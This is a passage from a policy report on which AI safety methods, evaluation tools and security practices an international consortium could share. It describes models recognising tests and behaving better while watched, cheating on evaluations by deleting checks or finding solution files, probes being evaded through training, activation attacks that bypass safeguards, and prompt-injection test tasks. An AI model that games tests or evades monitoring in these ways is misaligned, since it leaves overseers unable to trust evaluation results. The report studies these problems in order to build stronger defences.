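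Ren and colleagues studied a related problem in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*: whether the tests that researchers use to show progress in safety mostly measure general capability. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of dozens of models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities.
2. They combined each model's scores into one capability score, using the first principal component. This is the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible.
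3. For each safety test, they calculated the rank correlation between models' safety scores and their capability scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two put the models in exactly the same order, and 0 means that there is no consistent relationship between the orders.

Many safety tests, including a popular test of truthfulness, correlated strongly with capability. A developer could therefore improve its truthfulness score just by building a more capable model, then present the result as progress in safety. Other tests, including some of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), correlated much less with capability.

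In a hypothetical example, a consortium finds that existing models score 6 points higher on a safety test for every 10 extra points of capability. A new alignment method raises a model's capability by 5 points and its safety score by 4. The capability gain alone would predict 3 of those 4 points, so only 1 point looks like a separate safety benefit. The method seems a poor candidate for early release because it gives recipients a good deal of capability but very little extra safety.

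A test's correlation with capability doesn't establish whether a method that improves scores on that test also improves capability. A method could raise a model's score on a jailbreak test that has little to do with capability, and also make the model much better at writing software. The consortium could detect this only by comparing models trained with and without the method.

### Training on human feedback

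Developers usually call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its standard form, it works as follows:

1. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one in each pair.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). If A scores one point higher than B, the prediction is 73%.
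3. Developers train the original model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

AI safety researchers helped develop the method because people often find it easier to recognise good behaviour than to specify it in advance. People have disagreed for years about whether the method has mainly made AI safer or more useful.

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained on human feedback, gave both sides some evidence. InstructGPT invented facts less often than GPT-3 and produced less toxic text when users asked it to be respectful. But people also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year.

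Critics of the research argue that it turned language models into a successful product and drew money into the race to build more capable ones, while leaving the hardest alignment problems unsolved. People can only reward what looks good to them, so the method can teach a model to flatter users or hide its mistakes. Bucknall and colleagues also note that models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks despite such training.

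Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, defended it in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought it had affected the pace of AI fairly little, because other people would soon have found ways to make language models useful. He also argued that researchers needed to get the simple method working before they could tackle tasks that people can't easily judge. Avoiding it, in his view, would have hidden how capable the models already were, and progress might have been more abrupt once developers found out.

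The disagreement is partly about what counts as capability. Human feedback mostly makes a model's existing abilities easier to use, and InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests. A consortium that looked only at such tests might have recorded no spillover, even though the method made the models far more valuable to customers. A consortium should therefore also measure how much useful work people can get from a model, especially in AI research.

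The question can't be settled, because nobody can rerun the past decade without the method, but the consortium can decide what to release anyway. The basic method has been public since 2017, so withholding it wouldn't keep it from anyone. The consortium could also publish most of what it learns about how the method fails, which would help recipients avoid building flattering or deceptive models without giving recipients much new ability.

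The consortium should be more careful about sharing its unpublished improvements. For example, a reward model that reliably recognises good scientific reasoning or good software would let a recipient train its models to produce more of both. The consortium should probably withhold such techniques until new developers may build frontier systems, unless matched training runs show that the techniques do little to improve capabilities. If an improvement is essential to keeping advanced systems honest, the consortium could let recipients practise on a version limited to honesty.

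### Filtering dangerous material out of training data

A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, when developers train it on a large collection of text. If they remove dangerous material from that text first, the model doesn't learn it, and they don't have to suppress it later. This is especially useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because users can often undo safeguards added after pretraining.

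O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. They used questions about biology that stand in for truly dangerous knowledge, so that the experiment itself would be fairly harmless. Their full filter has two stages:

1. A keyword search looks for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass without further checks. About 92% of the pretraining documents did so.
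2. A small text classifier reads the rest and estimates whether each one contains the unwanted knowledge. This saves harmless biology papers that happen to use the same words.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One used unfiltered data. For the strictest version, they dropped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final part. Another version used the classifier in the final part, which reduced the share removed there to about 5%.

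The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. They did much worse on the biological questions, and no better than chance on those in the hardest format. This is encouraging evidence of low spillover for the procedure above, at least in small models.

The filtering also held up when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the filtered knowledge either, although it quickly weakened the other models' safeguards.

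The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so an attacker could easily afford to run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. They note that the datasets and tests they took their biological material from cost more than $200,000 to produce.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still readily use a passage containing the answer, so a model with web search could make up for much of what it hadn't learned. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics helped, but no combination they tested withstood retraining and supplied passages together. Filtering also seems to work less well for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, than for precise facts that appear in relatively few documents.

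O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents their filter had removed. A consortium has good reason to do the same. Every developer can use the filter's design, and it would teach them little about building more capable models because they already filter training text for quality. The removed documents, collected in one place, would teach readers the subject the filter is meant to exclude. Recipients don't need them to run the filter, so the consortium should probably never share them, even after new developers are allowed to build frontier systems.

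Classifiers and keyword lists fall in between. Developers can use a classifier that recognises documents about making weapons to filter a dataset, but someone could also use it to find such documents on the internet. There is a strong case for sharing classifiers for abuse material widely among developers. For weapons, the consortium could give the classifier to vetted recipients, or keep it and let them submit documents for checking.

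### Filtering in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used filtering on a much larger model in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the company's most capable open-weight system in the three-trillion-parameter class. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks before release, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability.

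Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

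Filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. But it left the released model below DeepSeek's, whereas the unfiltered version would have scored highest among the open-weight models compared. By that standard, Moonshot met its aim on this test, even though the model it released is still much better at hacking than its previous one.

The effect is much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, for at least two plausible reasons. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) concludes that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the filtering came too late to remove what the base model had already learned. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept, whereas knowledge about a particular virus is easier to separate from the rest of biology.

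The case suggests that a filter's value depends on the subject and on when developers apply it. A consortium that teaches filtering should also teach these limits, or recipients may rely on filtering too much. National law may also limit what the consortium can share. AsiaOne reports that China's draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities. Rules like these might make it hard to share a hacking classifier or the examples behind it, even to keep such material out of training.

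### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these activations that correspond to ideas or intentions.

A probe is one of the simplest tools. To build one that detects false statements, researchers record a model's activations while it processes statements they know to be true or false. They then fit a formula that separates the two groups, such as *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations, *w* gives each one a weight, and *b* is a constant. A positive result could mean "false", for example. Researchers can run the probe while the model answers new questions, to find cases where the model asserts something the probe classifies as false. They can also alter the activations and see whether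 the answers change, which helps show whether the pattern affects behaviour or only correlates with it.

The main reason to publish interpretability tools is that other tests are weak. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, and its activations might reveal this when its answers don't. Publication would also let outsiders check the tools. Researchers still disagree about how often interpretability beats simpler methods, and a consortium that kept its work secret could easily become overconfident in a tool that doesn't work. Recipients could also practise with the tools on small models, well below the computing limit.

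The main argument against publishing is that people who understand how a model works may find ways to build a better one. For example, in their 2022 paper *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues used a task drawn from interpretability research to find out what a more efficient kind of language model couldn't do, then designed a new version that could do the task. It is hard to know how much the earlier research contributed, since they used other tasks too. Still, the consortium couldn't count on predicting which of its findings would help people build better models.

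Internal access also helps people attack safeguards, because knowing where and how a model represents a dangerous topic is useful for both building safeguards and attacking them. In one of their attacks, O'Brien and colleagues altered a model's activations directly to get it to answer dangerous questions. This worked surprisingly well against filtered models on multiple-choice questions, though not when the models had to judge each answer separately. The filtered models became more resistant when the researchers added circuit breaking, which retrains a model so that dangerous topics no longer produce their usual activations.

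Another problem is that developers can train a model until a probe no longer detects a behaviour that the model still has. If the consortium uses certain probes to inspect recipients' systems, publishing those probes would make this easier. Descriptions of the probes could also end up in the training data of the models they monitor.

These arguments suggest different release rules for different methods. General techniques, tested on small or older models, seem worth publishing, because researchers already know many of them and outside criticism is valuable. Probes and detailed maps of the consortium's frontier models should go only to vetted recipients, and the consortium should keep back any probes it plans to use in inspections. If a finding explains how to train models much more efficiently, the consortium should withhold it until new developers are allowed to build frontier systems, even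 if it came from safety research.

### The three release groups

The placements below follow from the procedure and are tentative, especially for interpretability, where there is little evidence about spillover. They assume that the computing limit still holds. If outsiders were already close to the frontier, holding back a useful alignment method would protect much less, and the consortium should release more.

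| What the consortium could share | Group | Reason | What would change the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic training on human feedback, and its known failures | Publish | The method is already public, and knowing its failures helps developers avoid them | A particular failure report that works as a guide to attacking models should go only to vetted recipients |
| New feedback techniques and reward models that improve general ability | Hold until opening | Even a responsible recipient could build more capable systems within the computing limit | Matched training runs that show little spillover, or independent discovery by outsiders |
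| Designs and code for filtering training data | Publish | O'Brien and colleagues found large safety gains with little effect on general ability | Evidence from larger models of substantial spillover |
| Classifiers and keyword lists for weapons-related text | Share with vetted recipients | They can find dangerous documents as well as remove them | A secure checking service could replace direct access; a leak would be a reason to stop sharing new versions |
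| General interpretability techniques, tested on small or older models | Publish | Outside researchers can find errors, and recipients can practise safely | Signs that a technique helps developers train more efficient models or remove safeguards |
| Probes and internal maps of frontier models | Share with vetted recipients | They help detect hidden misbehaviour but also help people evade or disable safeguards | Wider release if they prove hard to misuse; holding them until opening if they reveal how to build more capable systems |

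## Handing over evaluation tools

Recipients also need to find out what their own systems can do and whether an alignment method has worked. Most evaluation tools are less risky to share than alignment methods, because measuring a model does little to improve it. However, some tests stop working once enough people have seen them, and a few could help someone build a weapon.

### The parts of an evaluation

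Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a company's computer network. Their evaluation has five parts:

- The test software gives the model its tasks and tools, keeps it in a sealed-off environment called a sandbox, and records everything it does.
- The tasks might be 50 simulated networks, each with a protected file to steal.
- The scoring rules might award a point for each stolen file. Where no simple check exists, testers often use a second AI model as a judge.
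- Elicitation methods draw out the model's full ability, for example through better instructions, extra tools or more time.
- Interpretation is the skill of deciding what the score means, such as whether a model that broke into 10 simulated networks could break into real ones.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers the first four parts. For example, it advises testers to adjust their elicitation on one set of tasks and take the final score from another, because instructions tuned on the scored tasks might suit only those tasks. The guide leaves out interpretation and tests of how a model tends to behave, so a consortium would have to write much of that teaching material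 itself.

The release groups from the previous section fit the parts of an evaluation fairly well:

| Part | Who could have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test software | Anyone | It contains no dangerous knowledge, and outside users find its bugs |
| Tasks on ordinary abilities and behaviour | Anyone, for a sample; the consortium keeps the rest private | Models can learn published tasks |
| Tasks on weapons and hacking | Vetted recipients, or nobody outside the consortium | They can teach an attacker or guide the development of a dangerous model |
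| Scoring rules | The same people as the tasks | A detailed marking guide contains the answers |
| Elicitation methods | Anyone, if they are well known; otherwise nobody until the opening | They also make models more useful |
| Interpretation | Anyone | It poses little danger, though people learn it mostly through practice |

Canada's AI safety institute has argued for a similar division. As UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the argument, evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold weapons-related and hacking datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models.)

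### Why some tests should stay private

A test question about weapons can help an attacker even without its answer. If it asks how to overcome a particular production problem, readers learn that experts think the problem matters. Fifty such questions form a rough list of obstacles, and the marking guide explains how to overcome them. Recipients could practise on harmless stand-in questions, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their filtering experiments, but stand-ins measure the danger less directly.

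Ordinary tasks, by contrast, can end up in training text once they are published, so a model may learn the answers even if nobody intended it to. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the tasks in a 100-task test and has also memorised the answers to 30 tasks chosen at random. It will score about 58, with 30 points from memory and 28 from the other 70 tasks.

Learning from a published dangerous-capability test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is a fairly safe mistake. The mistake is worse on a test of behaviour, because a model that has learned from a published honesty test, and from people's discussions of it, may behave honestly only in similar scenarios. A developer could also deliberately train a model to fail a published dangerous-capability test so that it looks safe.

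Secrecy only delays these problems, because a recipient that runs a private test on its own computers can copy the questions. The consortium would have to keep writing new tasks and reserve some for the readiness test.

A dangerous-capability test can also serve as a development target, as Bucknall and colleagues point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* A team that wanted a model for hacking could train 20 versions, test them all and keep the one that scored highest. It could also use the test score as the reward in training, so the model learned whatever made its attacks succeed. The better a test predicts success in real attacks, the more useful it is to such a team.

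Elicitation methods can improve models even more directly. Telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some reasoning models now have this in their built-in instructions. If the consortium discovers a similar method, it should treat the method as a capability improvement, even though its testers found it.

### Three tools already in use

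UK AISI released Inspect, its test software, to the public in May 2024. Testers use it to set up repeatable tests with several steps, score the results and compare models. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, other government institutions have adopted it, and METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, has built its own testing platform on it. Apollo Research, which also tests frontier models, dropped its in-house software after trying Inspect for three months. More than 240 people have contributed to the code.

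A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains over 200 ready-made tests. A London nonprofit now maintains it. According to Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* page, only approved contributors may now submit code changes.

In June 2026, UK AISI added the Engineering Playbook, which describes the infrastructure around the tests. It covers how to run untrusted code safely, track and control the use of outside models, and host very large open-weight models. UK AISI says that every team attempting serious evaluation has had to build much of this from scratch. The playbook may therefore be more useful to a new recipient than many more tests would be.

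Project Moonshot comes from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and is unrelated to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It combines standard tests with red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. People can run it from a web page, which suits the compliance teams and product owners that OECD's *Project Moonshot* entry lists among its intended users. The foundation is adding tests from a Singapore government guide, and AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* lists the five risks it covers: invented facts, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial prompts. These risks matter a great deal to a company launching a chatbot, but none is the kind of danger that would justify a consortium.

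Project Moonshot is also less mature than its age suggests. According to its project description, AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* (2023) was still a beta version in February 2026, when it had reached version 0.7.6. Government institutes have nevertheless used it for serious work. In its first joint exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, later renamed NAAIMES, tested the same model on Moonshot and Inspect, partly to discuss how the two tools could work together better.

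Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests how a model tends to behave. It works in three steps:

1. A researcher describes a scenario in a short text. In one, the model receives private information that could clear somebody of wrongdoing.
2. An auditor model acts out the scenario with the model under test, playing the user and simulating the results of any tools.
3. A judge model reads the record and scores it for deception, cooperation with misuse and other traits.

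Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI has used it to study whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as independent of any developer. A consortium that builds frontier systems and writes the tests might want to do the same. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* page describes a new add-on that tests models inside the coding software customers use.

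All three tools are free, so future recipients can learn them today. The consortium could mainly add private tasks, better elicitation and experience of testing frontier systems.

### What happened when national institutes tested together

The network's third joint exercise shows how much testers can disagree even when they share their tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how institutes from eight countries and the European Commission tested AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. One half of the exercise, led by Singapore, dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information:

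1. The institutes prepared 156 tasks, most of them adapted from public tests, with simulated tools such as email and banking. They translated these from English into eight other languages.
2. They ran two agents on every task in every language. Model A was large and closed, and Model B was smaller and open-weight.
3. Human annotators and two further AI models, C and D, judged the records separately.

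Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed only by refusing. Others were harmless requests that led the agent to a file with hidden malicious instructions. The agent had to ignore those instructions, and it failed if it refused the user's request. In a third group, the user asked for something without noticing the risk, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which included a password.

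Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and Model B passed 23%. These figures are rough because the institutes ran each combination of model and language only once, and with 156 independent tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* summary reports that two AI judges, Model C and Model D, disagreed with the human annotators on about 23% and 28% of tasks, respectively. The AI judges were usually more lenient. When an agent started on a malicious request and then stopped to ask a question, the annotators failed it for partly complying, but some AI judges passed it because it hadn't finished. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the AI judges classified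 the request as harmless.

The human annotators also disagreed with each other, for example about whether it was acceptable for an agent to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. When a case was unclear, some annotators still chose pass or fail, while others marked it as impossible to assess. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before testing starts.

UK AISI led the other half of the exercise, in which two open-weight models, E and F, attempted each hacking puzzle ten times. In the easier of two sets, each model solved about half the puzzles on some attempts but not on others, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide to its ability. The models also ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The two accounts of the exercise differ on a basic result. Seah and colleagues report that Model E did worse when the testers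 increased the randomness of its answers, but UK AISI attributes this to Model F in its summary.

A consortium could run exercises like this with recipients early in the transfer, before any recipient's permission to build depended on the outcome. Both sides would score the same records and discuss every disagreement. They could use open-weight models, so the consortium wouldn't have to reveal anything about its own.

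### Practising on weaker models

While the ban holds, recipients can practise only on models below the computing limit, but they will later have to evaluate far more capable ones. Some of what they learn will not carry over, but much of it should, including how to keep records, check an AI judge against human judges and look for faults in the test.

Weak models often fail harmful tasks because they lack the skill to complete them. In the joint exercise, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless English tasks, and Seah and colleagues say that frequent technical failures made it hard to tell how safely the agents would behave as they became more capable. An agent that agrees to commit fraud might fail only because it can't work the banking tool, and a more capable version might succeed.

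Recipients may also carry over settings that suit only weak models. In the hacking exercise, the testers doubled the amount of text an agent could process and produce on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, but the agents solved almost no extra puzzles. UK AISI warns that a more capable model might make good use of the higher limit. A recipient that kept the lower limit to save money could therefore underestimate what its first frontier system can do.

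More capable models may also find more ways to cheat. NAAIMES lists several that testers have to guard against, such as searching for answers online, finding a solution file left in the test environment, or deleting the checks a program is supposed to pass. A recipient whose practice models never cheated in these ways might not think to look for them.

### Models that recognise a test

The most serious difference is that capable models can often detect when they are being tested. If they then behave better than usual, the test makes them look safer than they are. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites Apollo Research's tests of Claude 4.6. The model's outputs mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo concluded its results couldn't provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment.

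If a new model takes fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than its predecessor, it may be better behaved, or it may more often detect that it is in a simulation. A recipient that had practised only on older models might not consider the second explanation.

A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly distort their results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary uses but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in only 1% of them. If they make the tests more realistic and it recognises only 40%, they will see it misbehave in 3%. The model will seem three times worse, although only the tests have changed.

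Testers can make evaluations somewhat more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that rewriting the scenarios and adding a classifier that made the auditor redo implausible moves together roughly halved how often Claude models said they were in a test. However, some models then overlooked the opportunity to misbehave because the researchers had hidden it among more ordinary material. The researchers also had no firm evidence about models that recognise a test without mentioning it.

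Some cues that a model is being tested are impossible to remove. A test of whether a model abuses authority has to give it authority, and that alone may make a capable model suspicious.

Anthropic suggests trying new scenarios on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily, to find out whether a scenario can provoke bad behaviour at all. Recipients could learn to write good scenarios this way, as long as they don't expect a frontier model to show bad behaviour as easily.

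### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a recipient runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when *p* is 1%. The recipient can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses.

The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but the trials can't establish that. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean trials rule out rates above 3/*n*. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most ten failures per million uses, the recipient would need about 300,000 clean trials.

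The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a recipient writes 300 versions of ten basic scenarios, the results may provide little more evidence than ten trials would. The evidence is also weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested. If it recognises 80% of the 300 trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 60 are informative, and they are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 5%.

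Repeated testing can mislead too. A model with a 1% failure rate has only a 4.9% chance of completing a set of 300 trials without a failure. But if its developer runs 20 sets, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 63%. A developer that reported only its best set would seem to have good evidence of safety. The consortium could prevent this by having recipients register each test before running it and report every result.

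Even honest, realistic trials are weak evidence that a model is free of rare but catastrophic failures. Bengio and colleagues add that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on the harm a model could do, since somebody else may find something worse. Recipients need to understand this before they build anything powerful, because a developer that has held back out of caution might otherwise take a clean result as a reason to go ahead.

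### Supervised access to the consortium's models

The consortium could deal with part of the problem by letting recipients test its frontier models. The models would stay on the consortium's computers, and recipients' staff would test them under supervision. Staff could see first-hand how the models recognise tests or find ways to cheat. The consortium could also train a model with a known hidden flaw and see whether a visiting team found it. This would assess a team's skill in interpretation much better than a written exam.

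Bengio and colleagues describe a related arrangement for outside auditors. Ideally, the auditor would have no direct access to the model's parameters, and the developer wouldn't know exactly which tests the auditor ran. They say that methods for building such secure systems exist, but that developers have put few of them into practice. For training, the consortium would probably have to give up keeping the tests secret, because its staff can't correct a team's work without seeing it.

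Access also carries risks, because recipients could save the model's answers and use them to train a better model of their own, even one below the computing limit. They would also learn roughly what frontier systems can do, which might make them more eager to build one. Bucknall and colleagues warn that partners with privileged access could compromise the test systems or the models themselves. The danger is greatest with models that have no safeguards against harmful requests, which testers often prefer because refusals can hide what a model can do.

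The consortium could limit how many questions a team asks, use harmless stand-ins for weapons tasks, and let teams take home only their scores. But NAAIMES advises testers to read the full records, especially of failed attempts, because average scores can hide misunderstood instructions, refusals and cheating, so a team that saw only scores would miss the experience it came for. The consortium could reasonably compromise by letting teams read the records on site but not copy them, and by keeping ordinary safeguards on for most sessions.

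Practice on the consortium's models won't fully prepare recipients for their own. In Anthropic's Petri tests, Gemini 3 Pro mentioned being in a test much less often than recent Claude models, so recipients can't assume that their first frontier system will behave like the models they practised on. They will have to write new scenarios for it and check again how often it recognises them as tests.

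## Sharing security practices and incident records

If a recipient has poor security, intruders can steal whatever a consortium shares with it. The consortium should therefore teach security before it shares the tests, classifiers and probes that it wants only vetted recipients to have.

Suppose thieves have a 20% chance each year of stealing a shared safety method from a recipient with weak security. Over a three-year transfer, the chance of at least one theft is about 49%. If better security cuts the annual chance to 5%, the three-year chance falls to about 14%. Teaching security also carries little risk of its own, because a thief would learn mostly defensive measures from a stolen manual on protecting data centres, and those measures do almost nothing to make an AI system more capable.

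Some members of the consortium may still be reluctant to share their security practices. The best security would keep out the intelligence agencies of the most capable states. Some of those states would probably be members, and they might not want to teach other countries how to resist their spying. A well-protected data centre is also a good place to hide an illegal training run, so the consortium would probably have to demand inspection rights in return for sharing these practices.

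### Five levels of security

In the 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the American research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues matched five security levels to five kinds of attacker:

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
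| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The report focuses on weights because a thief who copies them can run the model without any monitoring and try to remove its safeguards. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking, bribing staff and tampering with equipment before delivery. A developer that blocks most of these routes can still lose its weights through one it left open.

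Much of the later work concerns level 5. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, hosts a task force that is working on a roadmap and a standard for it. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people from AI companies, data centres, chip suppliers and national security are taking part. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of the standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. It adapts the US government's general catalogue of security controls to AI data centres and aims for level 5 by 2028 or 2029. They say only that a level 5 system "could plausibly" stop its attackers.

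The first version of the standard deals mainly with buildings, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan these years ahead. A recipient that read the standard only after building its data centre might have to rebuild it. The consortium should therefore share the requirements while recipients are still choosing sites, which could be years before any of them is allowed to train a frontier system.

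During the safety transfer, however, recipients have know-how to protect rather than frontier weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to techniques and design knowledge. Know-how is harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, while weights can stay on a few guarded machines. A thief can pick up some know-how from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A consortium would therefore need to require that recipients be able to protect know-how before they receive restricted methods, and weights before they receive capability rights.

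### What to standardise and what to keep confidential

A good defence should still work when attackers know its general design. Cryptographers have followed this rule since the nineteenth century by publishing the encryption method and keeping only the key secret. AI developers can largely follow the same rule in their security practices.

A data centre could physically limit how much data leaves it. If a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the outgoing connection can carry only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief using that connection needs at least 200 days. Publishing the limit does little harm, because knowing it doesn't help attackers get around it. But suppose an alarm sounds when unexplained traffic exceeds 5 gigabytes a day. An attacker who knows this can take 4 gigabytes a day and finish unnoticed in 500 days. The developer should publish the practice of setting such an alarm but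 keep the threshold secret.

| Subject | Shared standard | Confidential detail |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Two people must approve every copy | Who those people are |
| Outgoing data | A physical limit, with an alarm below it | The alarm's threshold |
| Staff | Which checks each role requires | The results of anyone's checks |
| Outside attack tests | How often to run them and how to grade them | Flaws that remain open |
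| Emergencies | Whom to tell, and how quickly | The order in which staff shut systems down |

Developers could also use confidentiality to hide poor security. The consortium could send inspectors to examine the confidential details on site and publish only the security level the recipient has reached. The inspectors would become targets for spies, so each should probably see only part of a recipient's defences.

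### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave defenders access to its model Claude Mythos Preview before the public could use anything like it. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The project launched on 7 April with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

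On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, many of them in neglected sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A consortium would follow the same order if it made security a condition of receiving restricted methods.

The head start was short, because Anthropic released Fable 5, its first model of this class for general use, on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the model's safeguards prevent ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it. The April partners had a head start of nine weeks, counted from the launch that month, and many had started several weeks before it. The organisations added in June had one week.

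Those safeguards let defenders keep some advantage after 9 June. That advantage would last until attackers had a comparable model without safeguards, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The best open-weight models in Moonshot AI's October test were already good at exploiting real flaws, though that doesn't show they matched Mythos. A consortium that wants every recipient to have a year to prepare should count the year from when the last important recipient gets access.

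The early results were good where organisations were fixing their own software. In a May update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

The project also changed how it gave access. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced products that run the successor model in the background and give users only its results, such as a suggested patch, so users can't ask the model to write an attack. A consortium could similarly help recipients it doesn't yet trust with the tool itself by scanning their systems and returning a list of repairs.

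### Few of the reported flaws have fixes

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find there. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites a count of that ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. As of 2 November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

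The true share of reported flaws that have been patched is higher. Anthropic counts 629 of 5,087, or about 12%, because it includes fixes from maintainers who never replied to the report. Cornelißen (2026) checked both sets of figures in *Glasswing* and adds that neither includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft make to their own software. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may partly explain its harsh tone.

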